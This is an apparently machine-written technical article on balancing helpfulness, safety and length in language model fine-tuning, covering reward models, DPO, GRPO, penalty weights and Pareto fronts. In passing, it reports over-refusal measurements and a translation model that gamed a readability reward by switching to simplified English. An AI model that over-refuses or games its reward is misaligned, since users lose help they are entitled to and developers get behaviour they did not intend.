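# Balancing several goals in language model fine-tuning: explicit penalties and preference-only training

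## How a language model is trained on several goals at once

Fine-tuning takes a language model that can already continue text and adjusts it so that its answers suit its users. Developers want those answers to be helpful, safe and reasonably short. These goals conflict, so every fine-tuning method determines how much of one to give up for another. One approach measures each unwanted property, such as length or harm, and subtracts a penalty for it from the score that training maximizes. In the other, people or models compare whole responses, and their preferences set the balance.

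*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compares two OpenAI models' answers to a request for the electrical set-up needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. The older model, o3, answered in full, with figures and parts. GPT-5 declined to give the figures, pointed to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist for a supplier. When the researchers reworded the request to sound more sinister, o3 refused outright, although the information at stake was identical. The full answer would be more useful than GPT-5's both to someone preparing a licensed display and to someone building a bomb. Training has to reinforce one of these two answers over the other, which requires a way to decide which one and how strongly.

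### From comparisons to scores

A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. In this role the model is called a policy, and fine-tuning shifts probability from some responses to others. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, provides a baseline for measuring how much the policy has changed.

To know which way to move it, developers usually collect comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. The Bradley–Terry model connects these choices to scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the first response scores $r_1$ and the second $r_2$, then

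$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of zero means an even split, a gap of one means that 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring response, and a gap of two means 88%. A reward model is a network that developers fit to the comparisons by adjusting its scores until the choices people made are as probable as possible under this formula.

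If 73% of annotators prefer GPT-5's answer about fireworks to o3's, the reward model should score it one point higher. The gap is the same whether the annotators disliked the risk or just liked the tidy bullet points, and a closely split vote produces a small gap whatever caused the disagreement. In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) object to reducing different reasons to one score. They argue that one score is adequate when the goals are measurable, comparable, stable across contexts and can legitimately be traded off. Unit tests for code come close to meeting these conditions, but the conditions don't hold when a very helpful answer is supposed to make up for a privacy violation.

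### The objective and its solution

With a reward model in hand, the obvious move is to push the policy towards whatever scores highest. That goes wrong quickly. The reward model is only reliable on responses resembling those it learned from, and a policy under heavy pressure can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference model:

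$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference model. This divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. A larger $\beta$ penalizes the divergence more strongly.

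This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy $\pi^*$ is the best one because, for any policy $\pi$, the objective written in terms of $\pi^*$ equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

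The formula multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by an amount that grows exponentially with the reward. Suppose the reference model gives the cautious fireworks answer nine times as often as the full one, and the reward model scores the full one a point higher. At $\beta = 1$, the full answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to the cautious one, so the cautious answer is still about three times as common. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, and the cautious answer almost disappears. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further a modest difference in reward can move the policy from the reference model.

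So $\beta$ affects helpfulness, safety and every other goal together, rather than weighting any one of them, because it amplifies whatever the reward contains. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and on summaries at $\beta$ values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. Smaller values produced longer answers on average. The preferred responses in their data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens (word pieces) against 75.7 in the dialogue set and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries.

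### Fitting the solution directly to preference pairs

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution above also works backwards. Take logarithms and rearrange, and the reward becomes a function of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

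The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a real language model. But Bradley–Terry needs only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute from a preference pair and two models, with $y_w$ the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

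DPO's implicit reward for a response is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is positive if the policy is more likely than the reference model to produce the response, and negative if it is less likely. Lowering the loss widens the gap in implicit reward between the winning and losing responses.

The update from a preference pair is larger when the implicit reward ranks the two responses in the wrong order, and it shrinks toward zero once the policy ranks them correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the language model can degenerate.

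The DPO loss has no explicit term for length or harm. If the preferred responses in the training pairs tend to be more cautious than the rejected ones, the policy becomes more cautious, by an amount that nobody specified. In its basic form, DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs without sampling new responses, so a response unlike any in the set gets no direct correction.

### Sampling and scoring in groups

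Reinforcement learning trains the policy on responses it has just generated. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for mathematical reasoning. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second large network to predict how well a response should score. GRPO replaces that network with a simple average, in four steps.

1. Sample a group of responses to one prompt from the current policy. The DeepSeekMath team used 64.
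2. Score each response. The score can come from a reward model, an automatic check of the final answer, or a formula that combines several measurements.
3. Subtract the group's mean score and divide by its standard deviation. The result is the advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r))/\text{std}(r)$.
4. Update the policy so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

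If four responses in a group score 3, 2, 2 and 1, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. Within one round of updates, a clipping rule removes the incentive to push a token's probability far from its value at sampling time.

The division in step three makes GRPO put extra weight on prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If half of the 64 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. If 63 are right, the single wrong one gets about −7.9. Some researchers drop the division for this reason, though the model then learns less from the rare success on a hard problem.

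The KL penalty appears here too. The DeepSeekMath team subtracted it in the training objective, with a coefficient of 0.04, rather than from the scores. The penalty is optional in practice. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out, so its objective has no KL term to penalize drift from the reference model.

Step two matters most for training on several goals at once. A developer can include anything measurable about a finished response in its score, and a penalty included there acts on the behaviour the policy is currently producing.

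### The Pareto front

None of this identifies the right balance, though some balances are plainly bad. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition, by which one model dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front. Along the front, improving on one goal means doing worse on another.

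*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports results to which this can be applied. The researchers used DPO to train versions of one Llama 3 model on different preference pairs. For the last row below, they sampled 16 responses per prompt and usually paired the best-scoring safe response with the worst-scoring unsafe one.

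| Model | Harmless responses (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.73 | 50.00 |
| DPO on safety pairs | 90.38 | 35.90 |
| DPO on helpfulness pairs | 30.00 | 68.32 |
| DPO on both, pairs picked from 16 samples | 99.52 | 54.41 |

Among the first three rows, models that score higher on helpfulness score lower on harmlessness, so none dominates another. The fourth model beats both the starting model and the safety-trained one on both scores. It does not beat the helpfulness-trained model, which scores about 14 points higher on helpfulness but about 70 points lower on harmlessness. The front therefore contains these last two models, and choosing between them requires an exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer would have to value one point of helpfulness at more than about five points of harmlessness to prefer the helpfulness-trained model.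 Huang and colleagues also report the plain average of the two scores, which amounts to an exchange rate of one for one.

A front drawn through a few trained models shows only the best results among those models, and other models may do better. The same researchers rewrote prompts so that each one called for both helpfulness and safety, and they used a different set of helpfulness data. The resulting model scored 96.54% on harmlessness with a win rate of 79.13%, beating the helpfulness-trained model on both measures. Some apparent trade-offs come from the training data and go away when the data improve.

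Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained a single policy that moves along a front as the weights given in its prompt change. They asked it which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed animals such as deer, ducks and elk. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused.

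### Where the exchange rate sits

With explicit penalties, the developer writes the exchange rate between goals into a formula. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes the typical set-up as training one reward model per goal and adding up their scores with weights that sum to one. Another version subtracts a cost from a single reward, $r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)$, so that one unit of cost cancels $\lambda$ units of reward. The cost $c$ might be the length of the response or the output of a separate cost model for harm, like the one Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained in *Safe RLHF*. If the full fireworks answer is one point more helpful and half a point more harmful than the cautious one, the two tie at $\lambda = 2$, and any higher $\lambda$ favours the cautious answer. Changing $\beta$ does not move this threshold, but it does affect how sharply the policy shifts towards caution as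 $\lambda$ rises above it.

The formula can multiply the scores for each goal instead of adding them. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues scored helpfulness and safety from 0 to 1 and multiplied the two. In a made-up example, a full answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety gets a reward of 0.27, while a limited answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.6. An answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. No fixed weight in a sum can guarantee this if helpfulness has no upper limit.

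Preference-only training has no explicit number for the exchange rate between goals, which is set partly by the labels. Chen and colleagues took 92,858 pairs of summaries that people had judged for quality and added a second label that always marks the shorter summary as better. The two labels disagreed in 60% of the pairs, meaning that people had judged the longer summary to be better. A policy trained only on the quality labels learns to accept extra length, even though no annotator stated how much to accept.

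The rest is in the mix of data. When developers pool helpfulness pairs $\mathcal{D}_H$ with safety pairs $\mathcal{D}_S$, Huang and colleagues point out, the loss becomes a weighted sum of two DPO losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\mathcal{D}_H) + (1-\gamma)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\mathcal{D}_S)$$

With 10,000 pairs of each kind and uniform sampling, $\gamma$ is one half. Tripling the number of safety pairs lowers it to a quarter, so adding data can change the balance between the goals unintentionally. Unlike $\lambda$, $\gamma$ does not directly set the trade-off between scores, because it multiplies losses, and its effect depends on what the model learns from the pairs in each set.

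The two approaches differ in whether a separate term penalizes unwanted behavior, not in whether training uses reinforcement learning or DPO. A team that trains one reward model on overall preferences and then runs GRPO against it, with no separate cost term, is also doing preference-only training, because the trade-off is inside the reward model. A single reward model may not handle both goals well. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained on one goal with reward models trained on both, and the mixed models do not consistently match the single-goal ones. The conflict varies by test. On adversarial tests that penalize answers which only look helpful, the harmlessness-trained model beat the helpfulness-trained one. To change the balance, a developer using explicit penalties edits a weight or a formula and trains again, while a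 developer relying on preferences alone has to change the labels or the mix of data.

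## Adding a fixed penalty or bonus to the reward

The simplest way to apply an explicit penalty is to train the policy on $r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y)$, with λ fixed in advance and the reward model unchanged. A bonus works the same way with the sign reversed, for instance when a developer adds a fixed amount to the reward for every answer in the right format. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens of response and trained a 3-billion-parameter model at λ = 0, 4 and 8. The penalty made the responses shorter.

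### The penalty weight as an exchange rate

The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective shows what λ does. For two responses to the same prompt, the normalizing term $Z(x)$ cancels, and the odds between them are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta r - \lambda\,\Delta c}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\Delta r$ is how much higher the first response scores and $\Delta c$ how much more it costs. λ acts as an exchange rate here, because when $\Delta r = \lambda\,\Delta c$ the exponent is zero and training leaves the odds where the reference model had them.

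Suppose β is 0.5 and the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers. One answer is 100 tokens longer and scores one point higher. The third column below shows how often the policy gives the longer answer, and the last column shows how often it does so if every reward model score is doubled.

| λ per 100 tokens | Net gain from the longer answer | Share of longer answer | Share with reward doubled |
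|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 88% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 95% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | −1 | 12% | 50% |

At λ = 1, the penalty on the extra tokens exactly cancels the reward they add. The split in that row is even because the reference model was equally likely to give either answer. If the reference model had given the longer answer 75% of the time, the policy would too.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of one point means that 73% of annotators would prefer the higher-scoring answer. With λ = 1, 100 extra tokens are therefore worth having only if at least 73% of annotators would prefer the longer answer. The threshold is 62% at λ = 0.5 and 88% at λ = 2.

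Lamparth and colleagues used a much smaller β of 0.02. At that value, a net gain of 0.1 points multiplies the odds by about 148, so a small error in λ can change which answer is more likely.

### Reward scale and units

Doubling the reward model's scores while keeping λ at 1 raises the longer answer's share from 50% to 88%, the same share it had with the original scores and no penalty. The penalty for the 100 tokens is still one point, but the answer's advantage is now two points.

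Raising λ to 2 restores the tie but not the rest of the original behaviour because, as Lamparth and colleagues note, multiplying a reward by some number at fixed β has the same effect as dividing β by that number. With no penalty, the longer answer now has a 98% probability rather than 88%. The developer has to double both λ and β to get the old table back.

A team could easily miss this, because doubling every score leaves the ranking of responses unchanged and so doesn't change the reward model's accuracy on a test set of comparisons. More generally, two reward models that rank every pair the same way can still produce different policies.

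Under Bradley–Terry, the scale of the reward depends on how often annotators agree, and a one-point gap always means that a predicted 73% of them prefer the higher-scoring response. If a company replaces a mixed crowd with trained annotators who agree more often, the gaps between scores widen even though the responses are no better. A cost model fitted to judgements of which answer is more harmful has its own scale, which depends on how often people agree about harm, and length is measured in tokens. Separate comparisons of quality and harm don't show how much extra harm a given gain in quality would justify, so the developer has to set that exchange rate, by judgement or by trial and error, and check it again whenever the reward model changes. GRPO's normalization does not solve this, because it rescales the combined reward without correcting any mismatch between its parts.

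Comparisons also don't determine where zero falls on the reward scale, because adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to all of a prompt's scores leaves every predicted choice the same. This shift doesn't affect training with an additive penalty, since the policy depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, but it does affect other ways of combining scores. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes passing scores through $\log \sigma$, which flattens high scores so that further gains on a goal already met count for little. The method must first subtract the score of a chosen reference response, so that zero means matching the reference. Suppose one answer scores 3 points above the reference on helpfulness and 3 below it on safety, while another matches the reference on both. A plain sum gives both answers 0,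 but after the transformation their totals are about −3.1 and −1.4, so the balanced answer ranks higher.

Units cause less trouble when the developer defines every score. *OmniSapiens* (2026), which presents a model for analysing social behaviour, gives its whole formula:

$$r = 0.8\,r_{\text{task}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.75\,r_{\text{length}}$$

On classification tasks, $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for the right label and 0 otherwise, and the format bonus is also 1 or 0. A right label in the wrong format earns four times as much as a wrong label in the right format. A length penalty of one unit would cancel nearly all the credit for a correct label. Free-text questions use the same weights, but $r_{\text{task}}$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1. Two answers that differ by 0.1 in similarity differ by only 0.08 in reward, which is less than half the format bonus.

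### Varying the weight to trace the Pareto front

A developer who does not know the right λ can train at several values and compare the results. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights in their work on Safe RLHF. This method works well only if each balance worth having can be reached with some weight.

*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) applies a standard result to policies with a KL penalty. In theory, if training can produce any distribution over responses, each weight has exactly one best policy, that policy lies on the Pareto front, and every point on the front is the best policy for some weight.

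This is because policies can be mixed. Suppose one policy averages 8 on helpfulness and 2 on safety, and another averages 2 and 8. Choosing between them by coin toss for each prompt gives an average of 5 on both. The mixture's KL penalty is never more than the average of the two policies' penalties. Every point on a straight line between two achievable points is therefore achievable, so the front cannot curve inward. Each point on such a front maximizes the weighted sum of the goals for some choice of weights.

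Evenly spaced weights still give unevenly spaced policies. Jiang and colleagues put a weight $w$ on one score and $1-w$ on the other. Written as a reward and a penalty, this gives $\lambda = (1-w)/w$, so weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 correspond to λ = 3, 1 and 1/3. At a fixed β, this weighting also strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward, by a factor of four at $w = 0.25$. Even after allowing for this, the policy moves along the front at a varying speed. For a single prompt, the speed is the variance of the difference between the two scores under the current policy, divided by β and multiplied by a factor that depends only on $w$. The policy therefore responds strongly to a change in weight while its probability is split between two kinds of answer, and barely moves once most of the probability is on one kind. In the worked example, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the longer answer's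 share by 23 percentage points, while raising λ from 2 to 2.5 lowers it by only 7.

To fix this, they train at evenly spaced weights, measure the gaps between neighbouring results, and then move the weights toward the stretches where the gaps are large. They tested this on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for factual faithfulness. The standard deviation of the gaps, divided by the average gap, fell from 0.65 to 0.30. The ratio of the longest gap to the shortest also fell, from 5.9 to 2.9, but its standard deviation was 5.4, so this drop is weak evidence of improvement.

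The guarantee assumes that any distribution can be chosen, but gradient training can only adjust the parameters of one network. A network of limited size may be unable to match the behaviour of a random choice between two versions of itself, and averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that for linear networks trained on several tasks, weighted sums cannot in general reach the whole front. This rules out a general guarantee, but those networks are far simpler than a language model, so the result does not show how much of the front a large model would miss.

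Training may also stop before reaching the Pareto front. Chen and colleagues distinguish Pareto-optimal points from Pareto-critical ones, where no small change to the parameters improves every goal, though a very different set of parameters might. Their own method adjusts the direction of each update when goals conflict, and they prove only that it converges to Pareto-critical points.

In one experiment, raising the weight on a goal lowered the score for that goal. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to write formal descriptions of processes, with rewards for syntactic, semantic and pragmatic quality. With equal weights, the syntax score was 0.926. When syntax got 60% of the weight, the score dropped to 0.662, because the policy had collapsed onto a narrow set of similar outputs that mostly broke the syntax rules. Leaving the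 KL penalty aside, this cannot happen if each policy is the best possible for its weights, because an old policy that was better on syntax would also score higher under the new weights. The optimizer had therefore failed to find the best policy for the new weights. A disappointing result from a sweep of weights is weak evidence about the trade-off itself, unless repeated runs agree.

Weighted sums have a different problem when they rank individual responses. *ParetoHqD* (2025) points out that if the available responses form a front that curves inward, a weighted sum picks only the endpoints. For example, suppose three answers to a risky question are scored for helpfulness and safety. Full instructions score 1 and 0, a refusal scores 0 and 1, and a general explanation scores 0.4 on both. With weights that sum to one, the explanation always gets 0.4 and the better of the two extremes gets at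 least 0.5, so the explanation never wins. This is consistent with the theorem, because tossing a coin between instructions and refusal averages 0.5 on both goals and beats the explanation. But that policy gives dangerous instructions half the time. A developer who would rather have the explanation every time cannot get it by maximizing a weighted average of these scores, whatever the weights.

### Switches, rules and products in developers' systems

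Large developers have often combined their scores in other ways. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta switched between two reward models to train its chat models. The safety score became the reward if the prompt was tagged as likely to elicit something unsafe, or if the response's safety score fell below 0.15. Otherwise, the helpfulness score was the reward. Neither case weighs helpfulness against safety, so on a tagged prompt, a useful safe answer has no advantage over a curt refusal unless the safety model happens to score it higher.

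The reward jumps when the safety score crosses the threshold of 0.15. Before training, Meta converted scores between 0 and 1 back to an unbounded scale by inverting the logistic function. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets about −1.8, while one with a safety score of 0.16 and a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets about 2.2. The choice of threshold therefore matters a great deal, and Meta checked it on labelled data. Of the responses that scored below 0.15, 89% were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. The other 45% would have received their full helpfulness score on an untagged prompt. Meta also rescaled the combined reward to a standard mean and spread, partly to keep it in proportion to the KL penalty. This rescaling cancels changes in overall scale like the one that caused the problem in the worked example.

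OpenAI's rule-based rewards went back to adding. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a safety policy into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a response contains a short apology or judgmental language. A grader model estimated the probability that each statement was true. The total reward was the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness, plus a weighted sum of about 20 such features:

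$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

The researchers fitted these weights using four responses of known rank for each training prompt. A prompt that called for a refusal, for example, had one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the forbidden content. They fitted the weights so that each better response would get a total reward at least one point higher than each worse one. Because the total includes the helpfulness reward model's score, the fitted weights are in the same units as that score. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, so a team can repeat it for every new reward model. Mu and colleagues also tried hand-set weights, at a base strength and at ten times that strength. These generally produced more over-refusal than the fitted weights, though they could also make the model safer.

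The team's own researchers judged three models on 353 prompts, 70 of which called for a refusal.

| Training | No unsafe content (%) | Safe requests not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6 | 98.1 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0 | 84.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 |

None of the three models beats another on both safety and over-refusal. The rule-based model scored 2.7 points lower on safety than the human-labelled model, but 12.3 points better on over-refusal. A developer who values a point of safety at more than about 4.5 points of over-refusal would still prefer the human-labelled model. Mu and colleagues ranked the rule-based model first by F1 score, an average that penalizes imbalance between the two measures, so their ranking also depends on how F1 weighs safety against over-refusal.

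By August 2025, OpenAI had moved to multiplying helpfulness by safety for GPT-5. The product also sets an exchange rate between the two, but the rate varies. For a response with helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, a small loss of safety must be offset by a gain in helpfulness $h/s$ times as large to keep the product the same. The more helpful an answer already is, the more a given loss of safety lowers its score. In the example with three answers, the products are 0 for the instructions, 0 for the refusal and 0.16 for the general explanation, which now scores highest.

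A refusal does not have to score zero. Yuan and colleagues counted two kinds of helpfulness, doing what the user asked and serving the user's wider goals. A high score on either was enough. When a full answer would lose too much on safety, the policy can still earn reward by giving a clear explanation or a safe alternative that serves those wider goals.

Multiplying helpfulness by safety requires scores with a fixed zero. An answer with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.6 has a product of 0.54, which ranks it above an answer with 0.5 and 1, whose product is 0.5. Adding one point to both helpfulness scores changes the products to 1.14 and 1.5 and reverses the ranking. A reward model fitted only to comparisons has no fixed zero, so its raw scores are unsuitable for multiplication. OpenAI's safety grader had a fixed zero because its scale ran from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the written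 policy to 1 for full compliance.

In a controlled comparison with a model trained to refuse, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% of the other model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. These results don't show that multiplying the two scores works better than adding them. The models differed in their whole safety training, including the example answers they learned from before reinforcement learning, and Yuan and colleagues did not compare the product with a weighted sum of the same scores.

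Some rewards for reasoning training also multiply their terms. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes training a small multimodal model with a reward that multiplies credit for the answer by a format penalty and a repetition penalty. A formatting fault therefore reduces the reward in proportion to what the answer earned, whereas the OmniSapiens formula subtracts a flat 0.2. BlueLM's length term applies only to correct answers, so a wrong answer gains nothing by being short.

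*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open-weight model, describes a single stage of reinforcement learning that uses different rewards for different kinds of task. Reasoning and agent tasks have a rule-based reward for the outcome, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. For general tasks, a model grades each response against a rubric written for that prompt. This description doesn't include the weights, so a reader can't use it to work out how many extra tokens would cancel the reward for a correct answer.

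DeepSeek did release two models that balance reasoning and length differently. It trained a variant called Speciale with a reduced length penalty. DeepSeek (2025) presented the main model as a compromise between reasoning and length, and Speciale as stronger on complex tasks but using more tokens. Speciale reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. However, DeepSeek also trained Speciale on reasoning data alone and added data and a reward method for mathematical proofs, so comparing the two models does not isolate how much the length penalty reduced the main model's ability.

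## Combining several rewards inside a training step

λ works as an exchange rate as long as training maximizes the penalized reward itself. GRPO trains on advantages instead, and dividing by each group's standard deviation changes what a weight means. In some groups the division cancels the weight altogether.

### Dividing by the spread

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the smallest possible group, two responses. Each response receives two rewards of 0 or 1, so its total is 0, 1 or 2.

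| Totals of the two responses | Advantages from normalizing the total (GRPO) | Advantages from normalizing each reward separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 | −1.4142 and 1.4142 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 |

Under GRPO, a response that meets both goals while its rival meets neither gets the same advantage as one that wins by a single goal. (The 0.7071 comes from a standard deviation that divides by the number of responses minus one. The four-response examples below divide by the number of responses.)

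*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, normalization keeps only the sign of the reward difference. A response that wins by 0.01 points therefore produces the same update as one that wins by 10. λ still determines which response wins, because the sign flips where $\Delta r = \lambda\,\Delta c$.

Larger groups keep more information, but λ can still cancel out of the advantages. *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the conventional length-penalized reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus λ times length. Suppose all four answers to an easy question are correct, with lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. At λ = 0.1 per thousand tokens, the rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. At λ = 0.001, they are 0.999, 0.998, 0.998 and 0.997. The normalized advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 in both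 cases, so cutting λ a hundredfold doesn't change them.

On a harder question, where two of the four answers are wrong, nearly all of the spread in rewards comes from correctness. At λ = 0.001, an extra 2,000 tokens lowers the advantage by about 0.004, compared with 2.83 on the easy question. If all four answers are wrong, the penalty has its full effect again and pushes the policy towards shorter wrong answers.

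A small bonus can dominate training in the same way. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes language model agents whose training collapsed when they received a small bonus at each step for accurate predictions. The software normalized scores across all the steps of about four attempts at a task, up to 200 scores in total. A single outlier among 200 scores can have an advantage of 14, compared with a maximum of 1.73 in a group of four. The researchers measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction, even though the bonus was bounded.

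*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows which reward dominates when GRPO adds several together. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the more variable reward. *APEX* (2026) reports the same imbalance in image generation.

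In one experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simplified English sentence, which the readability formula scored at 0.99.

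Whether the more variable reward should dominate depends on how the rewards' scales were set. If a developer has decided that one unit of harm cancels two units of helpfulness, and the responses to a prompt differ mostly in harm, then harm should determine the ranking. Adding the rewards first preserves that decision within each group. But adding the scores of an accuracy model and a readability formula at equal weight sets a trade-off that nobody chose, because their scales are unrelated.

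### Normalizing each reward separately

Ichihara and colleagues' solution was to normalize before adding. GDPO, which came four months later, does the same and adds another step. Liu and colleagues compute an advantage for each reward within the group and take the weighted sum,

$$A = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

and then normalize these sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

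The weight $w_k$ now sets how much one standard deviation of reward $k$ in that group counts. Doubling a reward model's scores no longer affects the result, which removes the scale problem that fixed penalties have. However, the developer can no longer give each point of reward $k$ a fixed weight, because one point now counts for $w_k/\text{std}(r_k)$ and the standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt.

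Suppose one of two answers scores 9 for quality and runs to 501 tokens, while the other scores 3 and runs to 500. With equal weights, quality adds 0.7071 to the first answer's total and length subtracts 0.7071, so the two answers tie. They would still tie if the first answer were 1,000 tokens longer than the second, because the size of the difference has no effect in a group of two.

Bigger groups have a milder version of this problem. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses in which the policy has nearly mastered one goal, so its scores on that goal differ only by noise of ±0.05. Normalizing each goal separately stretches that noise to ±1.41. On the other goal, one response is truly better and gets 1.73, while the other three get −0.58 each. If the noise lowers the better response's score, its total is 0.32, while a worse response whose score the noise raises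 gets 0.84.

Liu and colleagues avoided some of this by using a yes-or-no reward for length. Small differences in length then matter only at the limit, where one token can change the reward from 1 to 0.

Separate normalization doesn't always distinguish the cases that motivated it. *GDPO*'s plain-language summary warns that GRPO can give identical scores to an accurate but wordy answer and a brief but wrong one. In a group of two with equal weights, GDPO also gives both answers an advantage of zero, because the two normalized rewards cancel. The same happens in one of the paper's examples, where three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here, which is true for each reward separately, but the two advantages sum to zero for every response.

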